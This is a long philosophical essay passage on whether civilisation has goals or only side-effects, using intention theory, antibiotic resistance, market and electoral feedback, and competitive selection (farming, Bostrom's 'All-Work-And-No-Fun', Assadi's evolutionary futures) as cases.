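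Even if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, they would not support the descriptive claim. Fred's volition is box B, but he takes box A because he is mistaken about the boxes. Predicting what he will do requires knowing what he believes now, including his mistakes. In the same way, a wish that people would share after centuries of learning can't explain what they are doing today, because almost none of them have it yet.

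## Goals and side-effects of collective action

Most of the aims that people act on today are small and near. A farmer wants a good harvest, a shopkeeper wants to cover the rent, and a minister wants to get through the next budget. The side-effect objection to the collective-agent model starts from this fact:

1. People aim at local, near ends.
2. Nobody aimed at civilisation's largest effects.
3. An effect that nobody aimed at is not a goal.
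4. So at the largest scale, civilisation has effects but no goals.

Ngo raises the objection briefly while discussing whether a group of AI systems could be an agent. He writes that humanity took over the world across thousands of years without a unified plan, because many individuals tried to expand their own short-term influence. No one had to think centuries ahead; it was enough for individuals to make slightly better tools or explore slightly further afield.

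The claim that people pursue goals close to them in space and time is mostly right. Ngo mentions exceptions, such as people who spend their lives trying to influence the whole world through science, business or politics, and a few who hope to make a difference for millennia. But the scale of people's aims needn't match the scale of their effects. Columbus wanted a route to Asia, for example, and his voyage changed two hemispheres.

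The claim that nobody aimed at civilisation's largest effects has exceptions, such as the eradication of smallpox, which was deliberate. It holds for the rise of farming and for the growth of the world's population from one billion to eight billion in a little over two centuries. The most doubtful step in the argument is inferring that an effect is not a goal of civilisation because nobody aimed at it. Whether that follows depends on what aiming is and whether only individuals can do it.

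### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

An effect is intended if someone acts to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. It is foreseen but not intended if they expect it but act for other reasons, and unforeseen if they don't expect it. Effects of each kind can be harmful or welcome.

| | Harmful | Welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A navy blockades a port to starve it into surrender | Vaccinators wipe out smallpox |
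| Foreseen but not intended | A family drives to the coast, knowing that their car will add to the traffic | Parents vaccinate a child for the child's sake, knowing that this also protects the neighbours |
| Unforeseen | Early cigarette makers cause an epidemic of lung cancer | Early printers choose the dialects that sell best, and so help to standardise national languages |

The philosopher Michael Bratman illustrates the difference between intending and foreseeing with a well-known example, quoted in Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Two pilots want to weaken the enemy. One bombs a school to kill the children and terrify the population. The other, after worrying a lot about the children, bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door. Bratman holds that only the first pilot intends the children's deaths.

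Di Nucci objects that the two pilots might be hard to tell apart. Suppose both believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, that destroying the plant would too, and that neither can happen without the other. They then have the same motive and the same beliefs, so it is unclear where the difference in intention comes from.

One way to distinguish the two pilots is to ask what each would do if one effect could happen without the other. If the children had left the night before, the second pilot would still bomb the plant, but the first would have no reason to bomb the school. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses a test of this kind. Someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. They don't intend to kill that person, because they would have pulled the lever even if the person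 had been going to survive. The test can also distinguish closely linked effects of the same action. If the trolley stops only because it hits the person, whoever pulled the lever intended the collision but not the death.

When goal-dependence is applied to one person, an effect counts as a goal only if the person would have acted differently without it. This doesn't show that people are innocent of what they merely foresee. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, imagines Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She doesn't aim at the hangover, but she accepts it, because she has chosen a package that includes the risk of one. Getting drunk is her aim because it is her reason for choosing the package. Roughley calls the positive counterpart of acceptance "welcoming". A woman who cycles to work to save money may welcome getting fitter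 without cycling for that reason.

People can therefore choose an outcome without aiming at it. Many of those who caused the great harms of history knew roughly what would follow and went ahead, though critics of the collective-agent model sometimes write as if these harms just happened to people.

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why deliberate action has unforeseen effects. Merton argued that people may not know enough, or may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider any others, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Some people act on a basic value regardless of the results. A public prediction can also change what people do. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers,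 which helped persuade workers to organise and so made the forecast less accurate.

Merton distinguished unexpected results from bad ones. He also warned that people invent purposes afterwards, like a rider who falls off his horse and claims he was dismounting. Describing two centuries of falling child mortality as humanity's plan therefore requires some evidence that the plan came first.

### Order that nobody designed

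Some results of uncoordinated action are so orderly that they look planned. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He thought the multitude takes each step with "equal blindness to the future", even in enlightened ages. *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* explains that he was rejecting the idea that institutions and forms of government come from the foresight of a great legislator.

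The economist Friedrich Hayek took up Ferguson's phrase two centuries later in *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), where he blamed the ancient Greeks for misleadingly dividing everything into the natural and the artificial. A language fits neither category. English speakers gradually stopped saying "thou", largely because "you" was more polite, and the language lost its everyday singular form of address without anyone intending it. The Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #18* describes Hayek's own distinction between "constructed" orders, such as a business firm, which people create for limited purposes, and "spontaneous" orders, which result from human action without anyone deliberately creating them.

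The most famous examples of side-effects are welcome ones. In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), Bernard Mandeville described a hive that prospers because its bees are greedy and vain. Their luxuries keep millions of other bees in work, and when Jove makes them all honest, trade collapses. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) gives a milder example. A merchant invests at home instead of abroad to keep his money safe, but this also tends to increase the country's income. An "invisible hand" leads him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention".

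In Adam Smith's account of the invisible hand, a merchant serves the public while pursuing his own gain. He would make the same investment if it did nothing for the country, so his action does not depend on the country's income. The invisible hand therefore doesn't show that civilisation has ends its members can't see, though a defender of the collective-agent model might cite it as evidence. Smith's word "end" suggests a purpose, but his argument holds even if the public benefit is only a result.

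Hayek's position is even less helpful to the defender. He disliked calling the market an "economy", because an economy in the strict sense, such as a household's, serves a single ranking of ends. He preferred "catallaxy", meaning an order in which people with different or even opposed rankings can be useful to one another. He thought a market works well partly because its members don't need a common goal. Mandeville's position helps the defender slightly more. He held that a skilful politician's "dextrous management" turns private vices into public benefits, so he didn't think greed would produce good results with nobody in charge.

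### Bratman's marks of intention, and the case of antibiotics

To tell a goal from a side-effect, we need a more definite criterion than "looks planned", and Bratman's theory of intention supplies one. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people form intentions in advance, instead of making each decision when it comes up, because thinking takes time and because they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

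Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He then has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, he can't take the afternoon limousine, but he can still take the bus or a taxi. When the time comes, he will normally act on his plan. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a set of slides for a textbook on multi-agent systems, adds that agents track whether they are succeeding and tend to try another way if they fail.

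A person who intends to do something, rather than just wanting to, has to work out how to do it, avoid conflicting plans, and track whether they are succeeding. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman points out that he can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both. He would be irrational if he intended to do both.

A foreseen side-effect has none of the marks either. In the slides' example, someone who goes to the dentist expecting pain doesn't intend to suffer. If the visit turned out painless, they wouldn't look for another dentist. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) makes the general point that rationality commits people to intending some of the consequences of what they intend, but not all of those they know about.

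Antibiotics show the difference between a goal and a side-effect on a large scale. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it, but any resistant ones survive and multiply, and they may spread to other people. Over billions of courses of treatment, this gradually makes the drugs less useful.

| Mark of intention | Curing the patient | Making bacteria resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sets problems for planning | The doctor works out which drug to use and how much | No doctor works out how to toughen the bacteria |
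| Rules out conflicting plans | The doctor avoids drugs that would interfere with the treatment | No doctor rejects a treatment for keeping bacteria vulnerable |
| Guides the tracking of success | If the fever persists, the doctor tries another drug | If the bacteria stay vulnerable, nobody tries harder |

The doctor behaves like someone who intends to cure the patient, not to cause resistance. The only people whose behaviour suggests that they intend to cause resistance are a few laboratory researchers who breed resistant bacteria to study them.

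The effect is nevertheless very large. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that bacterial resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths worldwide in 2021, counting only people who would have survived if the drugs had worked. About 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection, but many of them would have died even if the infection had been treatable. On current trends, the study forecast 39 million deaths directly caused by resistance between 2025 and 2050.

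Resistance was also foreseen almost from the start. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that taking too little of it could make microbes resistant. Doctors who have prescribed antibiotics since then, knowing the risk, have accepted it in Roughley's sense. But many patients have never heard of resistance, so they can't have weighed it against their own recovery. Most of the world's resistance comes from the combined actions of people who foresee it and people who don't.

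### When governments adopt a plan

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines intention as "choice with commitment" and lists much the same marks of it as Bratman. Nearly everyone who knows about drug-resistant infections wants fewer of them, but that desire alone does not meet the definition. Governments began to commit themselves in 2015, when the World Health Organization's members adopted a global action plan. By 2024 more than 170 countries had national plans, and the UN General Assembly had set a target of reducing deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030, from a baseline of 4.95 million a year.

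The Dutch effort to reduce antibiotic use on farms is an example of a serious commitment. In 2010 the government told farmers to cut their use to half its 2009 level by 2013. Vets and farmers had to find other ways to keep animals healthy, and could no longer routinely dose whole herds. Officials tracked how much each farm used. The farmers met the target, and resistance in the animals' gut bacteria also fell. When they missed a further target of a 70% cut by 2015, officials drew up separate measures for different kinds of livestock.

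Limiting resistance was clearly a goal of the Dutch government. Resistance had been a side-effect for decades before an organised group with the means to act began to measure and reduce it. This is the best kind of evidence for the collective-agent model, and it refutes any version of the side-effect objection according to which nobody can ever bring such effects under control.

Worldwide, the signs of goal-directed action are much weaker. Governments have a target and measure progress, but only about one country in ten had set aside money for its plan when the UN adopted the target. The plans rule out few of the practices that conflict with them, and in many countries people can still buy antibiotics without a prescription.

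Bratman also holds that intentions are stable, meaning that people don't normally reconsider them unless something relevant changes. Otherwise they would be useless for coordination. *Practical Reasoning Agents* reports experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which simulated agents that never reconsidered their intentions did better than agents that reconsidered after every action when their surroundings changed slowly, but worse when they changed fast. Dealing with drug resistance requires both persistence and frequent reconsideration, because bacteria can become resistant to a drug within a few years of its release, while developing a replacement often takes more than ten. Health ministries have to revise their advice quickly and keep up their funding for longer than most governments last.

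An example from Bratman might help defenders of the model explain how one agent could have conflicting policies. An ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but playing both is still reasonable because it improves his chance of hitting one. Perhaps humanity is hedging in the same way when one country restricts antibiotics and its neighbour sells them freely.

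The comparison fails because the man has a single reason for what both hands do. He would be rewarded for hitting either target, and he judges that two attempts are worth the risk of shutting the machines down. Nobody judged that the world would do best with strict antibiotic rules in some countries and lax ones in others. A single agent would also have to weigh resistance against access, since many people in poor countries die because they can't get antibiotics. The *Lancet* study estimated that better treatment of infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050. Each government strikes this balance for its own patients, and the global balance results from their separate decisions.

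### The neuron reply

The strongest reply to the side-effect objection is that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. A person may want to become a doctor even though none of their neurons does. Each neuron fires or stays quiet depending on the signals that reach it. If a lack of goals in the parts proved a lack of goals in the whole, people would have no goals either.

This reply succeeds against the objection as stated, because "An effect that nobody aimed at is not a goal" is false if "nobody" refers only to the system's members. The flood committee raised the river bank even though two of its three members opposed it, which shows that a group can have an aim that most of its members reject.

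But the reply shows only that civilisation *could* have goals. The Atlantic Ocean is also made of parts that have no goals, and nobody thinks the ocean has any. A brain differs from an ocean in how its parts respond to results. The hunting cat's brain adjusts whenever the cat misses a mouse, although none of its neurons knows anything about mice.

The social theorist Jon Elster similarly argued that, in social science, an effect explains an activity only if it helps to keep the activity going through a feedback loop that someone can describe. His main targets were Marxists and sociologists who used functional explanation, which explains institutions by their benefits to a group or a class. He accepted that institutions often have useful effects that nobody intended or even noticed, but denied that such effects alone explain why the institutions exist.

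Marx, for instance, remarked that capital's rule grows stronger when talented people without money can become capitalists. Elster replied that this may well be true but doesn't explain why such people rise. They may rise because they are good at business. To explain their rise by its benefit to capital, one would have to show that they would no longer be able to rise if the benefit disappeared.

Elster also complained that defenders of functional explanation could rescue any claim by changing the time scale. If a policy damaged the class it supposedly served, they could reply that it served that class in the long run. Defenders of the collective-agent model could likewise always say that a war or a plague that set civilisation back would lead to more fun in the long run, and then no event would count against the model.

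The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster's demand for a mechanism was too strict. Before Darwin, naturalists had good evidence that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, although nobody could say how the benefit produced the bones. Cohen argued that if useful arrangements reliably appear wherever they would be useful, it is reasonable to believe that their usefulness explains them and to look for the mechanism later. This is a fair point about birds, because there are thousands of species to compare. Human civilisation as a whole is a single case, so a defender of the agent model needs the mechanism more than the naturalists did.

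A feedback loop is not enough to make an effect a goal, either. When bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, doctors turn to a stronger one, and bacteria then become resistant to that too as its use spreads. Resistance helps sustain the activity that causes it, but it is not the goal of that activity. For an effect to be a goal, the feedback has to correct the activity when it fails to produce the effect and let it stop when it succeeds, and a vicious circle does neither of these things.

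The amended objection is that an effect no member aimed at is not a goal of civilisation unless some process responds to that effect by preserving or correcting what people do. This version is harder to answer. Three large institutions might supply such a process.

### Prices, elections and science

Prices respond to scarcity faster than a government ministry can. If frost destroys much of Brazil's coffee crop, the price goes up, drinkers cut back, and growers elsewhere plant more. This is feedback, and it works even if the people involved don't know about the frost. If this process has a target, it is a balance between supply and demand. That balance reflects what people want only if someone has money to spend on it, and it leaves out harm to anyone who isn't party to the sale.

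A patient who buys antibiotics pays for the tablets but not for the extra risk of resistant infections in strangers. The price of new antibiotics causes a different problem, because doctors rightly keep a new drug in reserve and its maker sells very little of it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Anyone trying to limit resistance would have wanted the company to develop the drug, but doing so was unprofitable.

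Elections let people remove a government whose results they dislike. This pushes governments to improve roughly those results that voters in one country notice and blame on their leaders within a few years. In a 2009 study of American elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about fifteen dollars in later damage. In this case, elections pushed the government towards visible help after disasters rather than preparation for them.

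Science has its own feedback, because researchers check one another's results and drop many of the claims that fail. The target is beliefs that survive checking. This is how people learned that antibiotic resistance was spreading and which uses of antibiotics spread it most. But people can't decide which future to pursue from an accurate forecast alone. The same microbiology could help a state protect its antibiotics or build a biological weapon.

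These institutions correct different things, but they can also work together. After researchers showed that resistance was rising and that companies were giving up on new antibiotics, the British government changed how it paid for them. Since 2022 the National Health Service has paid a fixed yearly fee for two antibiotics, however few patients need them, so their makers no longer lose money when doctors prescribe them sparingly.

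This is quite close to the collective-agent model, with forecasts, choice and correction each affecting the next. But its target is a supply of working antibiotics for one country's patients, and particular officials had to connect the parts. Prices, elections and science don't link up this way on their own. Nobody has identified a similar arrangement whose target is the amount of fun in the distant future, and it is hard to see what signal could reveal drift from that target.

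### Whether small improvements add up to a direction

A defender of the model can make a simpler argument that doesn't rely on hidden goals. Parents want healthier children, engineers want safer bridges, and musicians want better songs. Nearly all of these people are trying to improve something. On this view, their combined efforts over centuries move civilisation towards a better world *because* they wanted improvements, even if no one intended the overall result.

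This view has considerable merit. It accounts for much of what has gone well, and it doesn't require a world government or a shared ranking of possible futures. It also avoids a weakness in Ngo's account of humanity's rise, which mentions only the pursuit of influence, even though many of the people who made slightly better tools presumably wanted to save their families some work.

But when each person does what is better for them, the result isn't always better for everyone. For example, a town might have 1,000 people, each with a mild infection that an antibiotic would shorten by five days. Each course of treatment also increases resistance a little, which later gives every person in town an extra 0.01 days of illness. A person's own treatment therefore saves them 5 − 0.01 = 4.99 days. But if everyone takes the drug, each person gains five days and loses 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so they all end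 up five days worse off, even though each treatment helped the person who took it.

If the side-effect were a fifth as large, each person would lose only two days and the town would gain overall. If the improvement were a vaccine that also protected the neighbours, the total gain would be greater than the sum of the separate gains. Whether small improvements add up therefore depends on their side-effects, which the improvers weren't aiming at. The defender's argument works for child survival, where one family's success rarely harms another's and often helps. It is much weaker for armies, advertising, and anything that draws on a shared supply, as climate change shows on a far larger scale.

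Insisting that every small step be an improvement can also rule out better outcomes that require things to get worse first. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill may end up on a small hill with a mountain behind it, because reaching the mountain would mean walking downhill first.

The parents, engineers and musicians also wouldn't change course if in five hundred years their small steps would lead to a rich and safe society where nobody makes anything new. Their efforts give civilisation a direction that someone looking back can see, but they don't give it a goal.

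People do sometimes notice where the small steps are leading and act on it, as Dutch officials did with farm antibiotics, and this is the defender's best answer. But the officials and their targets then explain the outcome, rather than the small improvements adding up.

### What each side has to concede

Critics of the model have to stop inferring from people's small individual aims that there is no larger goal. Whether an effect is a side-effect has to be judged for that effect at a particular time, and the answer can change when somebody starts to measure and correct it. Critics also have to accept that people knowingly tolerate many side-effects. Bratman thinks that the pilot who bombs the munitions plant doesn't intend the children's deaths, but he doesn't deny that the pilot kills them *intentionally*. Similarly, we can hold people responsible for making their antibiotics less effective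 without supposing that anyone wanted to.

Defenders of the model have to stop counting good outcomes as evidence of a goal, since Smith's merchant and Mandeville's bees produce good outcomes without aiming at them. For each goal they ascribe to civilisation, they need to state the target before they know the result and identify the process that corrects people's behaviour when the outcome moves away from the target. They can do this for smallpox and Dutch farms, but not yet for the long-run future.

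Adopting a goal later doesn't make earlier effects intentional. If governments one day bring antibiotic resistance fully under control, the resistance that built up between the 1940s and the first plans to address it will still have been a side-effect. Similarly, in Ngo's example, humanity took over the world without agreeing on what to do with it, and a later agreement wouldn't change that.

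## Competition and selection: change that nobody chose

A Dutch farmer who gave up routine antibiotics might have lost money to neighbours who kept using them. The government could ease that problem because its rules covered every farm in the country. Nobody has that authority over the whole world, so a practice that benefits whoever adopts it first can spread everywhere, even if most people dislike the result.

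Competition threatens dominance, the last of the collective-agent model's five assumptions. Even if people agreed on a future and planned for it, competition could still lead to a different one.

### Direction without a chooser

Under competition, people who refuse to join in lose ground to those who do. People can often avoid an ordinary side-effect more easily. A driver who hates traffic jams, for example, can stay at home and lose only the trip. But if one shop opens on Sundays and takes its neighbours' customers, the neighbours have to open too or risk going out of business. Before long every shopkeeper works on Sundays, total sales have hardly changed, and the first shop to close on Sundays again would risk losing customers to the others.

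Selection gives such changes a direction. It occurs when some variants last longer or spread faster than others because of a feature they have. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) discusses granite, which weathers into beaches because water breaks down the feldspar and mica but leaves the quartz. The grains don't reproduce, so the sorting stops when the softer minerals are gone. But where variants copy themselves, selection can keep building on its earlier results. Researchers distinguish selection from *cultural drift*, whose standard meaning is cultural change due to chance, as *A Computational Model for Measuring Adaptability Among U.S. Farmers* (2026) explains.

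Selection can act on groups and individuals in opposite directions. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) uses a formula that separates the two:

selection on a trait = covariance of success and trait between groups + average covariance of success and trait within groups

Imagine two villages of 100 people. In one, 80 people help guard the grain store, and in the other 20 do. Each person leaves one follower (a child or an imitator), plus a bonus equal to the share of guards in their village. Guarding takes effort, so each guard leaves 0.2 fewer followers.

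| | Well-guarded village | Poorly guarded village |
|---|---|---|
| Followers per guard | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Followers per non-guard | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Guards at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Guards a generation later | 128 of 164 (78%) | 20 of 116 (17%) |

Guards become a smaller share of each village, but their share of the two villages combined rises from 50% to about 53% because the well-guarded village grows faster. In the formula, the between-group part is +0.072 and the within-group part is −0.032. Nobody in either village was trying to change the region, though someone who saw only the regional totals might think the region had decided to take security more seriously. If both villages had started with 50 guards, the between-group part would have been zero and guarding would have declined in both.

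Selection can also preserve customs that work for reasons their followers don't know. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher, describes hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to look for caribou. Caribou learn to avoid places where people regularly hunt, so on this account the bones helped by making the hunters' movements random.

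In the 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander personified destructive competition as a demon. In one of his examples, rats on an island spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up and food runs short, a few rats give up art to search for food. More of their young survive, and after some generations no rat makes art, though none of them wanted art to end. Competition among individual rats is enough to explain the change, without a demon or any other larger agent.

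### What counts as an evolutionary future

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition uses the preferences of the people who held power before the competition began, because competition can change what people want. If competition eventually produced workers who loved working eighteen hours a day, they might be delighted with their world, but it would still be an evolutionary future if their ancestors would have rejected it.

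A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count as unchosen change. If the expanders, stayers and changers divided up the universe, they would have chosen that future, because it would be one of the deals they were willing to make. Competition that someone sets up for a purpose doesn't count either, as when a government makes firms compete for customers. Assadi also sets aside extinction, although failures to cooperate contribute to many extinction risks.

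He describes two ways an evolutionary future could become permanent. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. Or competition might change people's values, so that even if they later gained control of the future, they would choose differently from their ancestors.

An evolutionary future needn't be bad. In the interview, Assadi says he is mainly interested in whether anyone has the *possibility* of choosing, and that a process nobody chose could happen to produce something people would have wanted. This standard differs slightly from his written definition, which such a lucky result would not meet.

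### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers got more food from the same land, so their communities grew larger, and they tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived in a farming society.

A small advantage is enough to produce this result. Suppose farmers start as 1% of a region's people and their numbers grow 0.2% a year faster than the foragers'. They will be half the population after about 2,300 years and 99% after about 4,600. Over any fifty years, the ratio of farmers to foragers rises by only about 10%, which people without a census would probably not notice.

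Early farmers seem to have had worse lives than foragers in some important respects. Assadi cites reviews of the skeletal evidence reporting that they were more malnourished and diseased. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

The evidence on health is hard to interpret. Many diseases leave no mark on bone, and the rest usually take time to leave one, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. Health also varied by region and crop. Assadi concedes that early farmers left no account of what they wanted, and he presents the role of competition only as a plausible reading of the evidence.

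Farming eventually made cities, science and vaccines possible, and most people today would probably not want to undo it. But early farmers didn't plant crops to bring about these benefits, so the benefits don't show that humanity was directing the change. Farming is limited evidence about the future, though, because Stone Age people had no means of choosing between a farming world and a foraging one, whereas modern governments can at least talk to one another.

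### Three ways out

Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could in principle stop competition from deciding the future.

A world government could ban a practice that benefits whoever adopts it but leads to an outcome nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the growth of the largest political units from bands of foragers to superpowers might suggest that a world government comes next. It would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, most of the Earth's remaining habitable time would be left to its competing successors.

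Countries might form a world government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. But Britain's economy grew about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Even a very large economic lead might not make conquest possible. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more influence than its economy would suggest.

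Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves.

States have more trouble keeping such agreements. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by dividing the territory 60–40, but the larger share would make the first country stronger, and it might then demand more. Assadi discusses requiring states to pay deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty, and building machines to enforce agreements automatically. Rivals would have to trust the machines, though. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write a program that looked like it checked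 nuclear warheads properly but would secretly accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

The third condition would make coordination unnecessary. If defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farming societies couldn't reach them by sea. In the far future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that nobody can travel between them.

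None of these conditions would be enough to make humanity a single agent, because escaping competition would meet only one requirement of the collective-agent model. A world government could impose a future that most of its subjects disliked. If defence had a strong advantage over attack, many secure communities could each pursue a different future.

### A lower bound on the chance

If competition is sure to decide the future when all three conditions fail, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that they all fail:

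P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no estimates of his own. For illustration, if these probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the lower bound is 0.15. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

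The bound holds only if competition wins *whenever* all three conditions fail. Someone who thinks it would win in half of those cases gets 0.075 from them, so 0.15 is no longer a minimum. Competition might be too weak to overcome people's habits, or it might lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway, which wouldn't fit Assadi's written definition. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and stays in control long enough for the question to arise. With a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, 0.15 falls to 0.12.

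Even so, the calculation shows that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. Under the assumption, getting a bound below 1% requires giving each condition only about a one-in-five chance of failing (0.2³ = 0.008), or being almost certain that a particular one will hold. Both views seem hard to defend on present evidence.

### Who decides which technologies arrive

The economist Robin Hanson has given many talks about a future economy run by emulations, which are human minds copied onto computers. Audiences often objected that most people wouldn't want such a future, so it couldn't happen. In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson replies that these objectors were treating social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. Harsanyi's theorem uses a weighted sum to describe what a group *prefers*, but this is no reason to expect the group to get it. Hanson thinks people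 greatly underestimate how hard coordination is, and that new technologies have mostly appeared once somebody wanted them enough, whatever everyone else thought.

If each of 190 governments had only a 2% chance of permitting a technology, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would permit it would be about 98%. But governments influence one another. Assadi points out that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, which suggests that a shared refusal is sometimes possible.

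In *The Ride of Our Lives*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) takes the stronger position that humanity had little or no real choice about adopting fire, farming, science and fossil fuels. Societies that adopted them outcompeted those that didn't. He compares humanity to children on an amusement ride whose steering wheel does nothing, and believes we are heading for ecological collapse because competition rewards short-term gains.

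The argument is persuasive for farming, which arose independently in several parts of the world. It is weaker for democracy, which Murphy also lists. Readers objected that China has grown very fast without democracy, and Murphy replied that China might grow even faster if it gave its people more power. It is too easy to say that a practice was compulsory once it has become common. One reader complained that Murphy first denies that people have any control and then asks them to take some. Murphy answered that people who understand the forces acting on them might learn to resist them. The two claims are compatible, since people who have never had control can still learn to take it, but Murphy's hope does not support the view that civilisation already directs itself.

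In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson doubts that people would keep control even if they gained it. Hanson argues that plans have changed many details of history, but that competition and selection best explain most of its overall trends. A world government strong enough to manage competition would slowly "rot", as complex structures tend to, and would probably forbid people to settle other stars because distant colonies could escape its control. Empires have decayed in the past, but most had rivals, so it is hard to tell how long a government without rivals would last.

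### Whether fun would survive

Competition could eliminate the things we call fun. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy jokes, games, music and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least didn't hold them back too much. In a future economy, the most successful beings might be those that do nothing but dull, repetitive work. If so, beings that stop to play would gradually lose out.

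In Bostrom's other scenario, minds running on computers outsource their arithmetic to specialised programs, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. A mind that insists on doing these things itself may enjoy them, but it works less efficiently. If this outsourcing goes far enough, the economy might contain very complex machinery but no conscious beings.

The beings that keep their consciousness and their pastimes could lose by running out of resources and dying out, or by controlling an ever smaller share of the world's wealth even if their numbers don't fall. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

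Fun might survive competition because it is useful for showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, and dancing or wit may similarly advertise hidden qualities. Bostrom doubts that this will protect fun for ever. Future beings might inspect one another's abilities directly, much as lenders already trust a bank statement more than an expensive watch.

A preference that many people share can still have no effect on what survives. Suppose a million people all want playful, conscious beings to exist in the distant future and could pay to help preserve them. Each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else, and the playful beings disappear. A single country could tax drudgery and subsidise play, but it would then fall behind countries that didn't. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton, which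 would have no outside rivals, could control selection.

He doesn't predict that any of this will happen, but he argues against the "Panglossian" view that evolution, having produced minds and civilisations, will keep improving things. Past success is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, all observers would live on the remaining 0.1% and look back on a history of progress. And even if progress was nearly inevitable up to now, it may not continue.

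### Reasons to think competition is weaker than this

Many widespread practices seem to disadvantage the societies that keep them. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and fossil fuels make people ill. Not everyone will accept this example, but most people can think of another. If competition were as strict as Murphy suggests, such practices should be much rarer.

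Small groups have also designed institutions that lasted. Fifty-five delegates attended the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787, and Americans still live under it, with amendments. The founders of the major religions have influenced billions of people for far longer. These cases are good evidence that individual decisions can matter in the long run. But as at Bretton Woods, a few people made these decisions rather than humanity as a whole.

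Competition also sometimes supports what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that customs that badly damage a community tend to disappear when it loses to its rivals, and that the harmful customs that persist usually bring some benefit. The paper calls this an imperfect safeguard, because selection favours customs that spread, whether or not they make people happy. It adds that people can partly guide their culture deliberately, for example through education and criticism, which animals can't do with their genes.

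Wealth also weakens competition. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", in which economies grow faster than populations and people can hold beliefs and keep habits that don't help them survive. A fisherman on the edge of hunger can't stay wrong for long about where the fish are, but most people in rich countries can be wrong about many things and still have enough to eat.

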